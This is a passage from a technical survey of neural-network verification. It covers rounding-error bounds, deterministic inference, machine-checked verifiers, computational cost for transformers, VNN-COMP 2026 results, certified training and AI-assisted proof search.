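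One of their results shows how knowledge of a mechanism can reduce the rounding term. In a softmax over a million tokens, the ordinary bound allows a relative error of about a million times u. If only 100 tokens have appreciable weight and they come first in the sum, as they do when a head attends mostly to the first few tokens, the factor falls to about 140. A proof that a head concentrates its attention like this would therefore also tighten the bound on its rounding error.

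In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) avoid compounding by bounding each operation separately, using its actual inputs, and making no claim about the whole network. They wanted to check whether a remote provider had run the model it was paid to run. In transformers, the observed differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case limits. They also use a statistical limit that replaces n with about 4√n. For n = 4,096 this is 16 times tighter, but it holds only with 99.93% confidence.

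Yao and colleagues let an optimiser change the result of every operation by any amount within its worst-case rounding-error limit. The optimiser tried to push the model towards a close alternative answer, and succeeded in 58.6% of cases for BERT-large and 12.6% for Qwen3-8B, both running in float32. Even a perfect method for propagating the limits could not certify the predictions in those cases, because the limits allow a different answer. A proof would need tighter information about the individual rounding errors, such as measurements of the kind Murray uses.

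### Fixing the order of addition

Another approach is to make the executed network more predictable with *batch-invariant kernels*, GPU programs that split each sum the same way whatever the batch size. They are slower, adding about 14 milliseconds to a model's attention operations and 9 to 19 milliseconds to each of four groups of matrix products in tests reported in *CoRun* (2026).

Besides varying the batch size, a server may read a prompt in pieces, reuse stored results from an earlier request, or process several tokens at once. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define *deterministic inference* as producing the same logits, bit for bit, whenever the model, its configuration, the prompt and the initial state of the random sampler are the same. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used servers, vLLM and SGLang, in four configurations. Three of the four passed every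 comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every category of test on Gemma 3 4B.

Qin and colleagues' own server, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also proved that it is deterministic. A machine-checked proof shows that scheduling and stored results never change the inputs to an operation, and an automated analysis shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order on those inputs. The proofs still rely on the correctness of the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code and of the translation between the two proofs. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than the ordinary modes of both servers.

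Determinism helps a proof by making the order of operations known, although a server can still return the same wrong logits every time. By the first theorem of Szász and colleagues, interval evaluation in the same order and precision would then enclose the executed network's output. Backward substitution and the centre-and-radius form of matrix multiplication are faster, but they calculate in a different order from the network, so the verifier would have to give them up or add a rounding allowance to them.

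It would also need to account for exactly how the hardware rounds. Nvidia's GPUs multiply matrices in units called tensor cores. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), these cut off digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, in ways that Nvidia does not document and that differ between GPU generations. The standard rounding model therefore does not describe them, and a proof that assumes it may be false on such hardware. Batch-invariant kernels don't remove this dependence. According to *DiFR* (2025), their results are identical only while the model, the implementation and the device all stay the same, so a certificate for a language model as executed would have to specify all three.

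### Machine-checked verifiers

A bug in the verifier, or a mismatch between the network it analyses and the one that runs, can also produce a false certificate. Verifiers usually work on an exported copy of a network, and the copy may treat padding or attention masks differently from the original. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this mismatch by defining the network inside Lean. The same definition can then be interpreted over real numbers, float32 numbers, intervals or linear bounds, so the execution and the proof refer to the same network.

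TorchLean can compute bounds by IBP and CROWN, and it can check certificates from outside tools. Nobody has to trust those tools, because a wrong certificate fails the check. Brucker and Stell did earlier work of this kind in another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, where they imported trained networks and proved properties of them.

The same machinery should be able to check a residual bound if a researcher writes f and g as one graph with the output f(x) − g(x). But George and colleagues explicitly leave the GPU kernels unverified, so a bound checked in Lean applies to a GPU run only if those kernels compute what the Lean definition specifies.

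## Network size and computing cost

Accounting for rounding matters only if a verifier can compute the rest of the bound in a reasonable time. A convenient unit of computation is the forward pass, one ordinary run of the network on one input.

### The price of each method

A forward pass through a fully connected network with L layers of h neurons needs about L·h² multiplications. Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes about as much computation as two forward passes, regardless of the network's size.

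Linear relaxation needs a range for the input of every ReLU, and each range takes two backward passes, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. A backward pass from layer k takes about as much computation as running the network up to layer k, which is half a forward pass on average. The total is therefore roughly one forward pass per neuron, or L·h forward passes for L layers of h neurons. For six layers of 256 neurons, that is about 1,500. Doubling the width multiplies the computation by four for a forward pass and by eight for linear relaxation. Doubling the depth multiplies it by two and four, respectively. Optimising the slopes repeats the calculation at every step of the search.

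*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) represents a zonotope over p neurons as a centre plus a p × k matrix, with one column for each of k error terms. Each layer multiplies the centre and all k columns by its weights, which takes about as much computation as k + 1 forward passes. k starts at the number of uncertain inputs and grows by one with each unstable neuron, so it can reach L·h. Verifiers can limit k, which makes the method faster but less precise, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

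Branch and bound repeats one of these computations for every piece. In the worst case, just 30 unstable neurons produce about a billion pieces, though most searches stop far earlier.

### Long texts and wide layers

A transformer has a separate copy of each MLP neuron at every position in the text, and attention makes each copy depend on other positions. With n tokens, linear relaxation therefore needs n times as many backward passes, each covering up to n positions, so the computation grows at least as fast as n². State-space models take much less computation to bound. Xie and Alanwar point out that IBP needs a constant amount of computation per token in these models, and their certificates for a repeated text take the same amount for any number of repetitions.

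Memory grows in the same way. In a transformer layer with vectors of length 4,096 and an MLP with 16,384 neurons, the linear bounds on those neurons for one token need two matrices of 16,384 × 4,096 numbers, one for the upper bounds and one for the lower. These take up 0.54 GB in single precision. If all the vectors in a 100-token text can vary, each neuron at each position needs a coefficient for every entry of every vector, so the total grows by a factor of 100², to 5.4 TB. (If tokens see only earlier tokens, about half the coefficients are zero.) For GPT-2, whose vectors have length 768, the same calculation gives 189 GB. A verifier can use less memory by handling the neurons in batches and keeping only their ranges, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

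Linear relaxation is computationally feasible for GPT-2, which has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or about 3.7 million neuron activations over 100 tokens. At one forward pass per activation, it would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or ten minutes on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ per second, though attention might double that time.

A program could probably finish bounding GPT-2, but the resulting bound might not exclude anything. Bound propagation returns some number for any network that fits in memory. When Zhang and colleagues passed enclosures through GPT-2 layer by layer, the enclosures were already useless in the second layer. Better relaxations help. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) blends known linear bounds and adjusts the blend, and its advantage over earlier methods grows with depth.

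A large vocabulary also adds computation. Zhang and colleagues call it intractable to compute the slopes of all 50,257 GPT-2 logits, so they track only the leading candidates closely and use a cruder bound for the rest. In one set of 50 predictions, 25 passed the check on the leading candidates and failed only because of the cruder bound.

### The 2026 verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition provides the best public evidence of what verifiers can do. Each problem is a yes-or-no question, such as whether any change of at most ε to an image can alter its class, so a proof always gives a definite answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, and most tools ran on a machine with a single 24 GB GPU.

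α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 problems (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck solved 92% and PyRAT 79%. A deliberately simple entry, which ran an attack and then linear relaxation without any splitting, proved only 544 properties. This suggests that much of the progress depends on branch and bound, though the simple tool also failed to return results on several benchmarks.

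The next table compares α,β-CROWN's results with those that Kaulen and colleagues reported for 2025.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per problem, 2026 | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 100 s | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
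| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The problems can change from year to year, so a difference of two or three means little. Results improved clearly on CIFAR-100 but did not improve on the transformers.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but in some of its problems only one pixel can change. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer layers, but they have only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 problems. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but were much harder to verify. This was despite their designers making them easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing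 layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses fixed constants when the network runs.

Few verification benchmarks involve language. In one of them, safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a vector. The verifier checks only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, so the proof does not cover the language model.

The change most relevant to explanations may be a new file format for specifying properties that involve several networks, as a residual bound does. One new benchmark, "isomorphic ACAS Xu", seems from its name and format to compare aircraft networks with the same layout, although no description of it has appeared. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 of the benchmark's problems, and the next best tool solved 40.

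### Disputed answers

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This could be a breakthrough, but the benchmark cannot rule out a bug, because its designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample. A program that always answered "holds" would also have scored 200. ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, and the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks.

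The previous year's results show why this caution is reasonable. When Kaulen and colleagues scored without any numerical tolerance, the tool NNV got credit for proving 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties and α,β-CROWN got credit for refuting 29, so at least 19 properties must have counted as both true and false. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for counterexamples, 19 of NNV's proofs were scored as errors. NNV can also use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so not every "verified" answer in these tables is a proof.

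Some counterexamples from 2025 worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding. Allowing a tolerance deals with this but can lead to a true property being judged false. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the input to satisfy the problem's conditions exactly and reran the network in a fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output missed the conditions by up to 10⁻⁴ still earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof.

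The organisers still counted 180 incorrect or unsupported answers, excluding those from Agate, a new tool whose counterexamples a late bug had spoiled. NeuralSAT gave 94 of the 180 and α,β-CROWN gave one. Anyone can check a "violated" answer by testing the input that comes with it, but a "holds" answer usually comes with nothing to check. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof for "holds" answers too.

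### Spreading a verifier over several GPUs

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two large-model training techniques to the software behind α,β-CROWN. They used only two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the matrices of the linear bounds across GPUs. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 ReLU units and about a billion weights, it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. But each GPU had 48 GB, so the undivided calculation would fit on one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report only memory use for this network, so readers can't tell whether the bounds were informative.

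On smaller networks, tensor parallelism made the bounds looser because the program used IBP for some intermediate ranges to avoid communication between the GPUs. On a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, one lower bound fell by 792. The bound was still sound, but it would be too loose to answer almost any question about the classifier's scores.

The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. It assembles each layer's full matrix just before using it, so the arithmetic does not change. In eight tests on networks 256 neurons wide, its bounds matched the single-GPU bounds bit for bit. It lowered peak memory by 34 to 39% on networks with layers 4,096 or 8,192 neurons wide.

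A simple model shows why the saving is limited. For d layers of width h and P GPUs, peak memory is roughly

h²·(d/P + 1 + C),

where C is the number of bound matrices in memory at once. Adding GPUs shrinks only the first term. (The model underestimates the savings that Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured, so it is only a rough guide.)

In branch and bound, the adjustable slopes were the main memory problem, rather than the weights or those matrices. The six-layer digit classifier has 1.5 MB of weights, but its slopes took about 1.5 GB when the verifier handled 4,096 pieces at once. Dividing the weights saved no memory on this network or on a CIFAR-100 network with 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran a vision transformer, but it had only about 75,000 parameters.

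They report no gain in speed. An early test suggested a 27-fold speedup, but they then noticed that the two versions were doing different amounts of work. Dividing a branch-and-bound search among GPUs is a more natural way to save time, which they leave to future work.

### Training networks to have tight bounds

*Certified training* penalizes bad worst-case bounds while the network is learning, which lowers its accuracy. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs right. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks with certified training, where "certified" means that α,β-CROWN proved the network picks the correct class for every allowed change to the pixels.

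| Data and pixel change | Network | Correct | Certified | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wide network may be just as robust as the standard one at 2/255. The verifier certified a smaller share of images for the wide network, but it also failed to finish on more than twice as many, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

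Training for tight bounds can also interfere with a model's memory of its input. When Xie and Alanwar trained models to keep certificates for repeated texts, the minGRU-type models stayed accurate, but two of three Mamba models fell below 78% accuracy. A model that quickly loses information about its input is easy to certify, and the minGRU-type models retained no detectable evidence of a review after 4,096 further tokens.

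Ladner and Althoff retrained the surrogate rather than the network, because retraining a network doesn't help researchers who want to explain the original. They studied two kinds of surrogate, *sparse autoencoders*, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features, and *transcoders*, which imitate an MLP in the same way. With the published surrogates for GPT-2, both the certified error and the largest error that attacks could find were larger in later layers, so looseness in the verifier was not the only cause.

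Ladner and Althoff then trained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the set of errors that the verifier computes, leaving GPT-2 unchanged. This reduced the certified error by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%, to 13.9 on average. However, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest when words were replaced with synonyms. They attribute this to GPT-2, whose prediction changes for 21% of single-synonym replacements. The result also covers only one layer at a time.

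### Using AI to find the proofs

People found the shortest proofs in this field by studying one small network at length, a method that doesn't scale to thousands of components. An AI theorem prover could search for such proofs instead, and a proof checker would reject any invalid ones. Unlike a general-purpose verifier, the prover could look for facts about a particular network, such as two omitted components that cancel each other out or two matrices that stretch different directions.

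AI systems have become much better at writing proofs. In 2026 they proved several famous open problems in mathematics, and proof assistants checked some of those proofs line by line. The evidence about neural networks is more indirect. Wehbe and Bak used the coding agent Claude Code to create a verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second in VNN-COMP, where it solved 3,108 problems and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. This shows that AI can build a competitive verifier, but Vibecheck mostly combines known methods and does not explain the networks it checks. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) is more relevant because it automates the writing of provably sound bounding rules, but these rules apply to a type of operation, not to the mechanism of a particular network.

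Success in proving mathematical conjectures may not carry over to proving bounds on neural networks. A famous conjecture usually fits in a few lines, and mathematicians chose it because they expected it to be true for an interesting reason. A bound on GPT-2 is a statement about 124 million particular numbers, and there may be no explanation of why it holds that is much shorter than the calculation.

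A network can encode a 3-SAT problem so that a proof that its output stays above zero is also a proof that the problem has no solution. If every true bound of this kind had a short proof, with length polynomial in the network's size, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, some true bounds have no short proof, and even a more capable prover could not find one.

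This result concerns the worst case. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. Trained networks are also not built to encode such problems. The concern Gross and colleagues raised about small errors that look like noise is more relevant, because those errors occurred in a network they otherwise understood well.

The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, a program that supplied one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. An AI prover could try the reverse by proving that a network is equivalent or close to a simpler one and then bounding the simpler one. A good explanation of the network should make this possible. Certified training could help by producing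 networks that can be simplified this way.
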